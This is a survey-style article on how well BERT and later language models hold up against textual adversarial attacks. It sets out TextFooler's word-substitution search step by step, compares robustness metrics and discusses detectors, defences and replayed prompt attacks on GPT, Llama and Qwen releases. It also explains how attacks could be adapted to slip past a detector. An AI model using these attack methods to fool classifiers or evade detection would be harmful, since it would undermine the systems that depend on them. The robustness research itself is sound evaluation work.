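# Re-testing new language models against textual attacks: how changes in architecture and training alter robustness

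## Attacks on text and how robustness to them is measured

A language model takes in text and gives back an answer, such as the sentiment of a review, the solution to a maths problem or the name of a person. Robustness is the degree to which those answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that should make no difference. A misspelling, a synonym or an irrelevant extra sentence can make a model answer wrongly even if it does well on ordinary test questions, and researchers have written programs that search for such changes. Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018, and from earlier, smaller networks. Today's models are larger, learn from different data and sometimes have a different internal design, so it is unclear how much of that evidence still applies to them.

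A perturbation is a change to the input text that should not change the correct answer. An adversarial example is a perturbed input that a person or program has chosen because it makes a model err. Natural noise consists of the typing errors, scanning errors and rewordings that occur without an attacker. Testing with adversarial examples is a search for the worst case, while testing with natural noise comes closer to what ordinary users will experience. The two can give very different figures for the same model.

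### Why text is harder to perturb than an image

The study of adversarial examples began with images. An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, and numbers can move by tiny amounts. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual attack. The attacker picks a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the model gives input x something other than its correct label y, and then repeats one step:

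x_next = Proj(x + α · normalize(∇L(x, y)))

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The factor α sets the step size, and Proj moves the image back if it is too far from the original. After perhaps a thousand steps, the model can mislabel the image even though it looks unchanged to a person.

Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot make the tiny changes that are possible in an image. Even replacing one word with another, such as "good" with "fine", is a change a reader can see. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, note that attacks on text are therefore designed to preserve meaning, while attacks on images are designed to be imperceptible. Preserving meaning is hard, since changing one word can change the right answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension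 Systems*, compare two nearly identical sentences that state different facts, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881.

Researchers usually sort perturbations by the size of the unit that changes. A character-level change misspells a word, as when "terrible" becomes "terrbile". In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) list versions that swap letters, replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key or insert full stops, and note that a spell-checker easily detects such changes. A word-level change replaces a word with a near-synonym, as when "totally estranged from reality" becomes "fully estranged from reality". A sentence-level change rewords the whole sentence, as when "The committee rejected the plan" becomes "The plan did not get past the committee".

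Other attacks leave the original text unchanged and append irrelevant text. Jia and Liang used a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and a question asking which one was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The correct answer was John Elway, but when they added a sentence to the end of the paragraph about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model switched its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen reading-comprehension models, such sentences cut the average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 75.4 to 36.4.

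Jia and Liang distinguish two kinds of failure. A model that fails on a misspelling is oversensitive because it treats two equivalent inputs as different. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" is what they call overstable because it treats a sentence that merely resembles an answer as if it were one. A model could improve on one of these and stay just as bad on the other, and a single robustness score can fail to show this.

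### The TextFooler search

What an attacker can do also depends on access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-level black-box attack that needs the model's predicted label and the confidence score for that label.

1. Delete each word in turn and query the model again. The importance of a word w is the resulting drop in confidence in the correct label Y, that is, I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion alone flips the label, the score also adds the rise in confidence in the new, wrong label. Sort the words by this score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
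2. Take the most important word and collect up to 50 candidate substitutes. These are its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together. Keep only candidates with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence and use a separate program, a sentence encoder, to score how similar the new sentence is to the old. Throw out those below a threshold.
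4. Query the model on what is left. If any candidate changes the prediction, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and go back to step 2 with the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed on this input.

Most of the attack's power comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of movie reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. Removing the similarity filter has a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%. The filter also misses some substitutions that change the correct answer. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a text that mentions a kid in a red hat who is running, but "a girl is running" does not, and a list of near-synonyms may well offer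 "girl" for "kid". How often perturbed texts keep their correct answers is a separate and serious problem.

On BERT, after training on each task, the 2019 results looked like this:

| Dataset and task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, short movie reviews | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| IMDB, long movie reviews | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
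| Yelp, business reviews | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| AG's News, news topics | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
| SNLI, does one sentence follow from another | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |

At the time, BERT was comparatively robust. On IMDB, the same attack reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, to 0.3%, and that of a convolutional network to zero.

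These numbers are old and describe a classifier with 110 million parameters, but BERT's close relatives did little better. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler on BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using short movie reviews. Clean accuracy was 91.5% for BERT, 93.8% for RoBERTa and 95.2% for DeBERTa. Under attack, accuracy fell to 6.6%, 7.8% and 8.6%, respectively.

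### The measures, and how they disagree

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, complain that the field has no unified metrics, and one experiment can yield several different-looking results. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack turns 60 of those 90 into errors.

- Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the model gets right, is 90%.
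- Accuracy under attack, the share of all inputs that it still gets right after perturbation, is 30%.
- The attack success rate looks only at inputs that the model first answered correctly. The attack broke 60 of 90, so the rate is 66.7%.
- Relative degradation is the accuracy lost divided by clean accuracy: (90 − 30) / 90, again 66.7%.

Success rate and relative degradation are equal here because the attack skipped the ten inputs the model already had wrong. They can differ under natural noise, because rewording a question sometimes turns a wrong answer into a correct one. If the same 60 answers go wrong but five of the ten wrong ones become correct, accuracy after perturbation is 35% and relative degradation is 61.1%, even though two thirds of the originally correct answers still failed.

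Definitions also vary between papers, or seem to. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts success over initially correct inputs and accuracy under attack over all inputs, as above. Wang and Lin report relative degradation under the name "performance drop rate". Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples, which could mean something else, but their figures show that they too leave out inputs that were wrong before the attack. The LSTM's accuracy on Yelp falls from 96.0% to 2.1%, a drop of 93.9 points, and 93.9 / 96.0 gives the 97.8% success rate they report.

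The choice between absolute and relative loss can reverse a robustness ranking. Among Jia and Liang's sixteen models, Mnemonic Reader fell from an F1 of 78.5 to 46.6, and a simple logistic-regression baseline fell from 50.4 to 23.2. The baseline looks more robust in absolute terms, losing 27.2 points against 31.9, but less robust in relative terms, losing 54.0% of its original score against 40.6%. Absolute loss favors weak models because they have less to lose. Relative loss can understate the damage because it ignores the score a model would get by guessing. On two-way questions, where guessing is right half the time, a model that noise reduces from 90% accuracy to pure guessing has lost everything useful, but its relative loss is only 44%.

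Measures of how much performance a model loses under attack mean little without its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unperturbed text. Wang and Lin left the generative models Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B out of their benchmark because both did worse than BERT on the unperturbed tasks. They thought a low attack success rate would be misleading for a model that is often wrong even without an attack.

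A success rate also depends on the attack as much as on the model. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a word-level attack that uses only the predicted label, not confidence scores, and is limited to 100 queries. Against BERT on Yelp, it succeeds on 9.7% of inputs. The success rate calculated from TextFooler's figures on the same dataset is 93.2%, but that attack used confidence scores, averaged 827 queries and changed 13.9% of the words, compared with 1.0% for PivotAttack. The comparison is rough because each team trained its own copy of BERT, but it would still be badly misleading to treat the 9.7% as a measure of BERT's robustness in general.

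An attack that keeps the worst result from many tries also counts mistakes that would have happened anyway. Jia and Liang saw this in human readers, who scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with a single added sentence picked at random, and 79.5 when the test took the worst result from up to five added sentences. Current language models have a similar problem because they often choose their words partly at random. *MSCR* (2025), an attack on maths questions, leaves this randomness on while it tries one substitute word after another until the model answers wrongly. A model that fails a question one time in twenty without any perturbation has a 64% chance of failing it at least once in twenty tries. The largest drop in *MSCR*, 49.9 points on the school-maths set GSM8K, is probably too big to explain this way, but some part of it may be.

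### What a standard Transformer does with its input

BERT, its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and most current language models are Transformers, unlike the earlier LSTMs and convolutional networks. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. "Terrible" may be one token, while "terrbile" breaks into several fragments that rarely appeared together in the training data. Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position take in information from other positions, with weights computed separately for each input. A changed word early in a question can therefore affect how the model processes a number at the end. In BERT, every position can attend to the whole text, and a final layer turns the result into a label. GPT-type models attend only to what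 came before. They predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat, so an early error remains in the text used to predict every later token.

### Why a result may not carry over to a new model

When a new model withstands an attack that broke an older one, the simplest explanation is that the attack was never aimed at the new model. A replayed attack takes adversarial examples made against one model and reuses them on another, while a fresh attack searches for examples that fool the model under test. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, it classified 90.2% of them correctly, and it classified 87.9% correctly of those that had fooled an LSTM. A fresh attack reduced its accuracy to 13.6%, so the replay alone would have made BERT look almost immune. On SNLI, which has very short sentences, replay did more damage and left BERT with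 59.3% to 67.7% accuracy, but a fresh attack left it with 4.0%. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) also found, across the early literature, that attacks lose much of their strength on models and data other than those they were made for.

Replay takes little compute and can prove that a model has a weakness, but it cannot show that a weakness has gone. *MSCR*, a recent paper, reports that fresh attacks lowered the GSM8K scores of nearly all of twelve open models by more than 20 points. Replaying the same kind of examples on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o lowered their scores by 15.9 and 17.2 points. These results don't show whether those two models are more robust or the examples simply suited them less well.

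Even a fresh attack can fail to find a model's errors. TextFooler guides its search by changes in the model's confidence, so it gets little guidance from a model that is almost always 99.9% confident. Wang and Lin, drawing on earlier work, call this an illusion of robustness, because the errors remain but the search no longer finds them. Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are fresh attacks designed with knowledge of the model's architecture or defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the attacker to build the adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified. Adaptive attacks are difficult to design well. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although almost all had already been tested with attacks that the defences' inventors called adaptive. Most of these defences were for image classifiers,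 and no single strategy worked on all thirteen. This is a concern for text models too, because a new architecture may disrupt an old search program in much the same way as a defence does, even if nobody intended it to.

A new model may also tokenize its input differently. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tests whether adversarial examples made against one model also work on others, across 63 models, varying one feature at a time. The baseline was two copies of the same model differing only in random initialization. On news topics, with a synonym-swapping attack, a different tokenization scheme lowered the share of examples that transferred by 28.6 percentage points relative to that baseline. A different architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, different word vectors by 8.5 and different depth by 6.6. Another attack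 algorithm produced the same order but effects of only one to three points, so the ranking looks more reliable than the effect sizes.

How often adversarial examples made against one model fool another also depends on which model they were made against. Examples made against LSTMs fooled models of the BERT family 19.0% of the time, while examples made against the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. It is hard to say why the BERT family was fooled less often, because its models differ from LSTMs in tokenizer, architecture and amount of training all at once. Yuan and colleagues suggest training data and tokenization as causes. Separating such causes requires comparing two models that differ in architecture but are alike in size or training data.

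Training can change how well an attack works even when the architecture stays the same, because it changes what a model relies on. Models learn shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to predict the answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. Kumar and Mishra describe models that label two sentences contradictory because one of them contains "no" or "never". An attack that disturbs such a cue is less effective against a model that has stopped using it, and a new model may have shortcuts of its own that the old attack doesn't touch. Liang and colleagues offer a fairly clean comparison, testing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after extra training on the task, with the tokenizer, architecture and size unchanged. Their attack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 46.2% on Yahoo question topics and from 16.1% to 3.9% on Yelp reviews.

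## Attacks from the BERT period replayed on nineteen later models

By 2023 researchers could train models far larger than BERT, but many robustness papers still used BERT as their baseline. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues tested how much of the older evidence held for nineteen later models in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023). They trained each model separately on standard language tasks, a step called fine-tuning. The models ranged from T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, to OPT-13B, with about 13 billion. These models are now old, so the study is mainly a history of the first few years after BERT.

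The nineteen models cover three kinds of Transformer. RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 are encoders, like BERT, and learn from passages with some words masked or replaced. GPT-2 and OPT are decoders. T5 combines an encoder with a decoder and was pretrained on a mix of gap-filling and various supervised tasks. Because the families differ in architecture, training data and size at once, the study can show that a weakness persists but rarely why.

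Three of the four tests reuse questions that other researchers wrote earlier, so a good score on them has the same limits as resisting a replayed attack. The fourth uses old attack programs to generate new attacks.

### Old test sets on newer models

Gupta and colleagues went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 pairs of datasets in which researchers train a model on one and test it on the other. On 14 of these pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on its own dataset and lost no more than three points on the other. For example, T5-11B trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, scored 96.0% there and 97.5% on Yelp business reviews. For most of the 14 pairs, even a small model met both criteria, and further work on them is unlikely to reveal much about robustness.

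Many of the other pairs remained hard, including almost all of those for checking claims and recognising paraphrases. A benchmark's results can therefore depend on which pairs it includes. MNLI is a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI, a similar dataset, but did poorly on DNLI, which comes from dialogues. GLUE-X, a later benchmark, includes SNLI but not DNLI, so it misses this weakness.

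A challenge set is a collection of questions designed to expose a particular weakness. Gupta and colleagues considered only models that scored at least 85% on the standard test, and reported the best result among them on each set. The table below shows a selection of these results, with F1 in the last row and accuracy in the others.

| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Standard test | Challenge set |
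|---|---|---|---|
| C-IMDB | Movie reviews edited slightly to reverse the sentiment | 96.6 | 94.5 |
| Breaking NLI | Sentence pairs that differ by one word | 91.2 | 97.9 |
| HANS, subsequence part | The second sentence copies words from the first but doesn't follow from it | 92.2 | 70.3 |
| ANLI, third round | Sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models | 92.1 | 49.6 |
| PAWS-QQP | Question pairs with nearly the same words in a different order | 93.1 | 50.9 |
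| AddSent | A misleading sentence added to a paragraph | 93.8 | 84.1 |

The sentiment set was no longer difficult, while the best model on PAWS-QQP did about as well as random guessing. These are the best scores, so a typical model in the study did worse. A HANS-style example is "The judge behind the lawyer smiled", which contains the words "the lawyer smiled" but does not imply that the lawyer smiled.

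Jia and Liang made AddSent in 2017, and the sixteen models they tested averaged an F1 of 36.4 on it. Some of the rise to 84.1 is surely progress, but some may come from an easier test. Jia and Liang kept only the added sentence that lowered each model's score the most. Gupta and colleagues used a stored file with 2,560 examples made from 1,000 questions, which suggests that they scored every added sentence separately. They also found that the public files of adversarial questions include 1,000 unperturbed ones, which make up more than half of the 1,787 entries in the smaller file. At least one earlier paper had left them in.

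The data used for fine-tuning may matter as much as the model. T5-11B trained on WANLI, a newer and more carefully built collection of sentence pairs, passed every part of HANS and two other challenge sets that models trained on the older data had failed. However, its accuracy on WANLI's own test set was only 78.3%, and Gupta and colleagues judged success here by the absolute gap between that score and the score on each challenge set, which favours weaker models.

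### CheckList and contrast sets

CheckList, a method from 2020, is modeled on unit tests in software engineering. Some of its tests are very simple examples of the task. Others make a harmless change and check that the answer stays the same, or make a meaningful change and check that the answer changes accordingly. In the QQP dataset, for example, the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. A model that labels two questions as duplicates should still do so after a typo is added, but its answer should usually change if "not" is added to one of them.

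Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on their QQP models. All nineteen had more than 89% accuracy on the standard test, but their CheckList accuracy was much lower, falling to 51% for OPT-125M. Every model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests. On seven tests, no model scored above 60%. CheckList typically builds many examples from one sentence template, so a very low score on a test can come from a single misunderstanding repeated many times. Even so, these are elementary skills, and the standard test did not reveal that the models lacked them.

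Larger models did better overall, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several individual tests, the next larger model in the same family was about ten points less accurate. Llama-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B, both released in 2023, did no better than the older T5-11B after the same fine-tuning.

Contrast sets take a question and edit it slightly so that the correct answer changes. They therefore test for overstability, Jia and Liang's term for failing to react to a change that matters, and are not perturbations. The score is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. For these tests, Gupta and colleagues used Flan-T5-11B, a T5 model further trained to follow instructions, and gave it eight worked examples in each prompt.

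Flan-T5's consistency was far below its accuracy on the original questions. Some of that gap is expected, because a model that is right 90% of the time and makes errors at random gets both members of a pair right only 81% of the time. The comparison with 2020 is more informative because it uses the same measure at both dates. Consistency had risen a lot on four datasets, including IMDB movie reviews. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and DROP, which requires some arithmetic, Flan-T5's standard scores had improved but its consistency had not improved as much.

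Prompting the model to explain its reasoning first did not raise consistency on any dataset. That finding is about prompts with worked examples, so it may not hold for later models trained specifically to reason. Llama-2 and Tülu-2 were on average less consistent than Flan-T5, despite being newer.

### A stricter attack success rate

Gupta and colleagues ran five older attack programs against all nineteen models. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, DeepWordBug edits characters, and TextBugger mixes character and word edits. The researchers drew 100 texts each from MNLI and the news-topic dataset AG's News.

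Written as a formula, the usual attack success rate is

ASR_usual = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y]

where C is the set of inputs that the model first classified correctly, and the sum runs over those inputs. For each one, y is its correct label, x′ is the perturbed version and f(x′) is the model's new prediction. The bracket counts 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On this measure the old attacks worked about as well as ever. TextFooler succeeded on 94.9% of MNLI inputs against GPT2-XL, and the figures that Jin and colleagues gave for BERT on SNLI work out at 95.5%. GPT2-XL has about fourteen times as many parameters as BERT.

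The formula compares the new prediction with the old label, which only makes sense if the edit left the correct answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues found that it often had not. They also argued that a real system would try to detect altered inputs before answering. Their stricter rate counts an attack as successful only if it meets three conditions:

ASR_strict = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y and y′ = y and D(x′) = real]

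Here y′ is the correct label of the perturbed text, and D is a detector that classifies each text as real or as an attack. GPT-4 supplied y′. For D, the team trained a separate copy of BERT to tell ordinary texts from ones that TextFooler had altered. A detector that flagged every text would reduce the strict rate to zero, so the team also measured false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI texts and 0.8% of ordinary news stories.

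TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's edits were not in the detector's training data, and its success rate fell by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI and 20.3 points on the news stories.

For anyone reading the older literature, the most important finding is that the edits often changed the correct label. On MNLI, this happened in about 40% of cases on average for three of the five attacks, and more often for BAE. For news stories, the figure was 11% to 32%. This difference is expected, because a story about football is still about football after a few words change, whereas a single word can determine whether one sentence follows from another. One of the researchers also read a sample of perturbed texts and judged 35% of TextFooler's MNLI examples invalid, meaning incomprehensible or impossible to label with confidence, compared with 17% for DeepWordBug,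 which misspells words.

Many of the "errors" in earlier papers were therefore probably not errors. Excluding these cases lowers the attack success rates, but the problem affects the original BERT results as much as the newer ones, so the lower rates do not suggest that later models had become more robust than BERT.

### How much of the drop is real

The fall from 94.9% to 6% combines a correction for changed labels with the effect of a defence, a second model that acts as a detector. If TextFooler changed 40% of the labels for GPT2-XL, as it did for the average model, removing those cases would leave an attack success rate between 55% and 60%. The detector accounts for the rest of the fall. GPT2-XL itself would therefore still have given wrong answers to more than half of the perturbed inputs, and the 6% describes the model and detector together.

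GPT-4's labels add some uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10–20%, and on MNLI it agreed with the human reader on 80.0% of the TextFooler examples that the reader could label at all. If GPT-4 misses 20% of real label changes and reports a change in 20% of the texts whose label stayed the same, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 33%. That is still high enough to undermine the usual measure. Having GPT-4 label the unperturbed texts too would be a useful control, because any existing disagreement with the dataset looks like a change of label.

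The detector is a more serious problem. None of the five attacks was designed to avoid it, and TextFooler was tested against a detector trained on TextFooler's own output. An adaptive attacker would search only among edits that the detector lets through. Tramèr and colleagues' success against published defences is a strong reason to expect that such a search would work. BAE got past this detector more often than the other attacks did, although it was not designed to.

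Later work on detectors supports the same worry. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) masked important words one at a time and measured how far the model's internal representation of the text moved. It moved almost twice as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones. A detector trained on this signal from TextFooler examples reached an F1 of 0.904 on TextFooler, 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack, which like BAE uses BERT to suggest replacements. So TextFooler seems to be a good attack to train on. But a detector trained on DeepWordBug dropped from 0.943 to 0.649 when tested on BERT-Attack, which is lower than the 0.667 it would get by flagging every text if half of them were adversarial.

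If one MNLI input in a hundred were an attack, a detector with a 6.6% false alarm rate would flag more than six ordinary texts for every attack it caught. The 6% success rate is best taken as a low figure, since it applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. It also comes from at most 100 texts, or about six successes.

### A recent study that found perfect robustness

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*. TextFooler succeeded against BERT 93.75% of the time, but attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5 had a 0% success rate. If this were right, a small advance on BERT would have been enough to solve the problem.

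The figures can't support that. The BERT test used 100 sentences from SST-2, and BERT classified only 48 of them correctly before any attack. TextFooler then made it misclassify 45 of those 48. But SST-2 has two possible answers in roughly equal numbers, so 48% is no better than guessing. In *UAT-LITE* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned BERT gets 92.0% on SST-2, and 81.6% after random character swaps at a rate of 5%. The BERT that Gidatkar and colleagues attacked had most likely not been fine-tuned for the task.

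The RoBERTa test was even smaller. RoBERTa got 7 of 20 inputs right, and BERT-Attack failed on all 7. (A summary table in the same paper gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would leave only 4 inputs to attack.) If the attack's true success rate were 35%, seven failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The inputs supposedly came from SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but they averaged under nine words, too short to include the paragraphs. RoBERTa and Flan-T5 were each tested against only one kind of attack.

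Chance is still not a good explanation for a rate of exactly zero. A simpler one is that the model gives the same answer to every input, so no edit can change its prediction. It would be right whenever that answer happened to be correct. The published numbers are what this would produce, but they do not prove that it happened. Gidatkar and colleagues also treat the 240 queries needed for each attack on RoBERTa as the computational overhead of its robustness, but the attacker has to run those queries, not the defender.

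A much larger test contradicts the result for RoBERTa. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, fine-tuned thirteen models on SST-2 and ran fresh attacks on all 1,821 sentences of its test set. Seven of the models are listed below, with their accuracy in per cent before and after each attack.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
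|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 124 | 94.8 | 5.9 | 33.1 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 95.2 | 10.4 | 41.9 | 20.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 | 95.5 | 13.0 | 42.1 | 23.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 435 | 96.5 | 9.9 | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| OPT-350M | 331 | 93.3 | 4.7 | 30.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 | 93.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 16.9 |

RoBERTa-base was slightly more accurate than BERT on clean text but slightly worse under TextFooler, which succeeded against it 93.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B, released in 2024, did no better than BERT under the same attack. DeBERTa-v3-large did improve on BERT under TextBugger, keeping 48.2% accuracy against BERT's 30.4%, so the measured progress depends on the attack. These results use the usual measure, which doesn't check for changed labels, and Gupta and colleagues' objection applies to them. Such a check would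 generally lower the success rates, but it's hard to see how it could reduce 94% to zero.

### Defences and newer encoders

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks to test a defence called PuRe. After the model turns a text into vectors, one per token, PuRe finds the direction in which those vectors vary most and removes it. The idea is that this direction mostly reflects common words and grammar, which attacks can exploit, and carries little of the meaning needed for the task. In their experiments, PuRe raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% for BERT, but only from 5.7% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

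Removing three directions instead of one brought Qwen2.5 to 13.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. The researchers think that decoder models such as Qwen2.5 spread the relevant information over more directions than encoders do. Without the defence, the same attack succeeded about equally often against the older and newer models, but the defence was very effective on the older model and gave the newer one little protection.

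Attack papers have been slow to stop testing on older models. Liang and colleagues tested their attack, published in 2026, on Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but also on a convolutional network and an LSTM with fixed word vectors, designs that were already old when BERT appeared. There is a reasonable case for keeping one old model as a common reference point, but a paper that used only old models would show little about current ones.

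ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, handles longer texts and runs faster than its predecessors, but there seems to be no published TextFooler test of it. The closest evidence comes from a different task. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT to tell AI-written news articles from human ones, and included altered texts in its training to make it more robust. When allowed to misjudge 1% of human texts, it caught only 48.8% of AI texts altered by a mixture of paraphrasing, reordering and other sentence-level changes. Giving the model extra measurements of how much a text differs from a cleaned-up version of itself raised this to 82.6%.

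This task mostly avoids the problem of changed labels, since an AI-written article is still AI-written after someone swaps a few words. The numbers are still uncertain because the test set contained only about 109 human texts, so a 1% limit depends on roughly one of them. Teja and colleagues also gave only ModernBERT this robustness training, so the result does not show whether BERT would have done worse.

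A newer encoder is also not necessarily stronger in general. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* compares the two designs after pretraining both on the same French data. The older DeBERTaV3 learned more from the same amount of data and scored higher overall, while ModernBERT was faster. These results are on clean text, but they suggest that some of ModernBERT's reported advantage came from its training data. A robustness comparison between the released versions would likewise be unable to separate the effects of design from those of training data.

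A more radical design change does seem to help against typing errors. PIXEL is an encoder that has no tokenizer and instead reads a picture of the text, cut into small patches. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) tests BERT and PIXEL on the same texts with increasing levels of typing errors. The errors were random rather than chosen by an attacker. At the highest noise level, 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 23.7% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2% of its own. The errors made BERT's inputs about 30% longer, because its tokenizer broke the misspelled words into more pieces, but the number of patches in PIXEL's inputs barely changed.

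## Successive releases of GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Developers usually release several versions of a model under one family name, and users may expect each to be at least as robust as the last. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on 33 models: versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 1 to 3 from Meta, and Qwen 1.5 to 3 from Alibaba. They concluded that newer versions are not consistently more robust. The GPT results support this conclusion fairly well, but many of the Llama and Qwen figures seem to reflect a scoring problem.

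### Clean and adversarial parts of a prompt

Most of the models in the previous section needed fine-tuning on each task. The models in this section get the task in the prompt, which Liu and colleagues divide into parts. The instruction explains the task and lists the allowed answers, and the question is the text to classify. Some prompts also include three worked examples, called demonstrations. Each part can be clean or adversarial, which gives four combinations without demonstrations and eight with them. Comparing each combination with the all-clean prompt shows which part causes the errors.

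One adversarial instruction is an ordinary request to classify a text as positive or negative, followed by the meaningless string "5yWbBXztUY". One adversarial question is a sentence about actors so charming that you would be happy to hear them read the phone book, with "happy" replaced by "jovial".

The adversarial instructions came from PromptBench and the questions from AdvGLUE, two existing collections whose makers had searched for examples that fool other, mostly smaller models. All the attacks are therefore replayed, so a good score does not show that a model would withstand new attacks aimed at it. Liu and colleagues say they used existing examples mainly because querying GPT models for several weeks was expensive.

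The tests cover SST-2, MNLI, QQP and two more tasks, QNLI and RTE, which each have two possible answers. QNLI involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The clean questions come from GLUE, a standard benchmark. Some AdvGLUE examples come from other datasets instead of being perturbed versions of GLUE examples, so accuracy on the two benchmarks can differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

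### Ten GPT releases

The table below shows relative degradation, in per cent, when both the instruction and the question were adversarial and the prompt contained no demonstrations. A negative number means accuracy rose. RTE is left out because of a problem with its scores, described further down.

| Release | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 68.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 23.7 |
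| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 93.9 | 60.6 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 54.4 | 23.4 | 10.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 29.2 | −6.2 | −1.0 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 preview, November 2023 | 29.4 | −3.7 | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 32.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 56.5 | 25.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 35.3 | 13.2 | −0.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 36.8 | 12.2 | −3.5 | 17.9 |
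| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 37.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 17.0 |

The November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 did worst on all four tasks. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was only 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for the June release and about 50% for random guessing. Liu and colleagues found that its outputs often ignored the required answer format. Much of its poor score therefore seems to come from failing to follow instructions rather than failing to recognise the sentiment of a review. That would still cause trouble in software that expects a fixed label, but AdvGLUE was built to find a different weakness.

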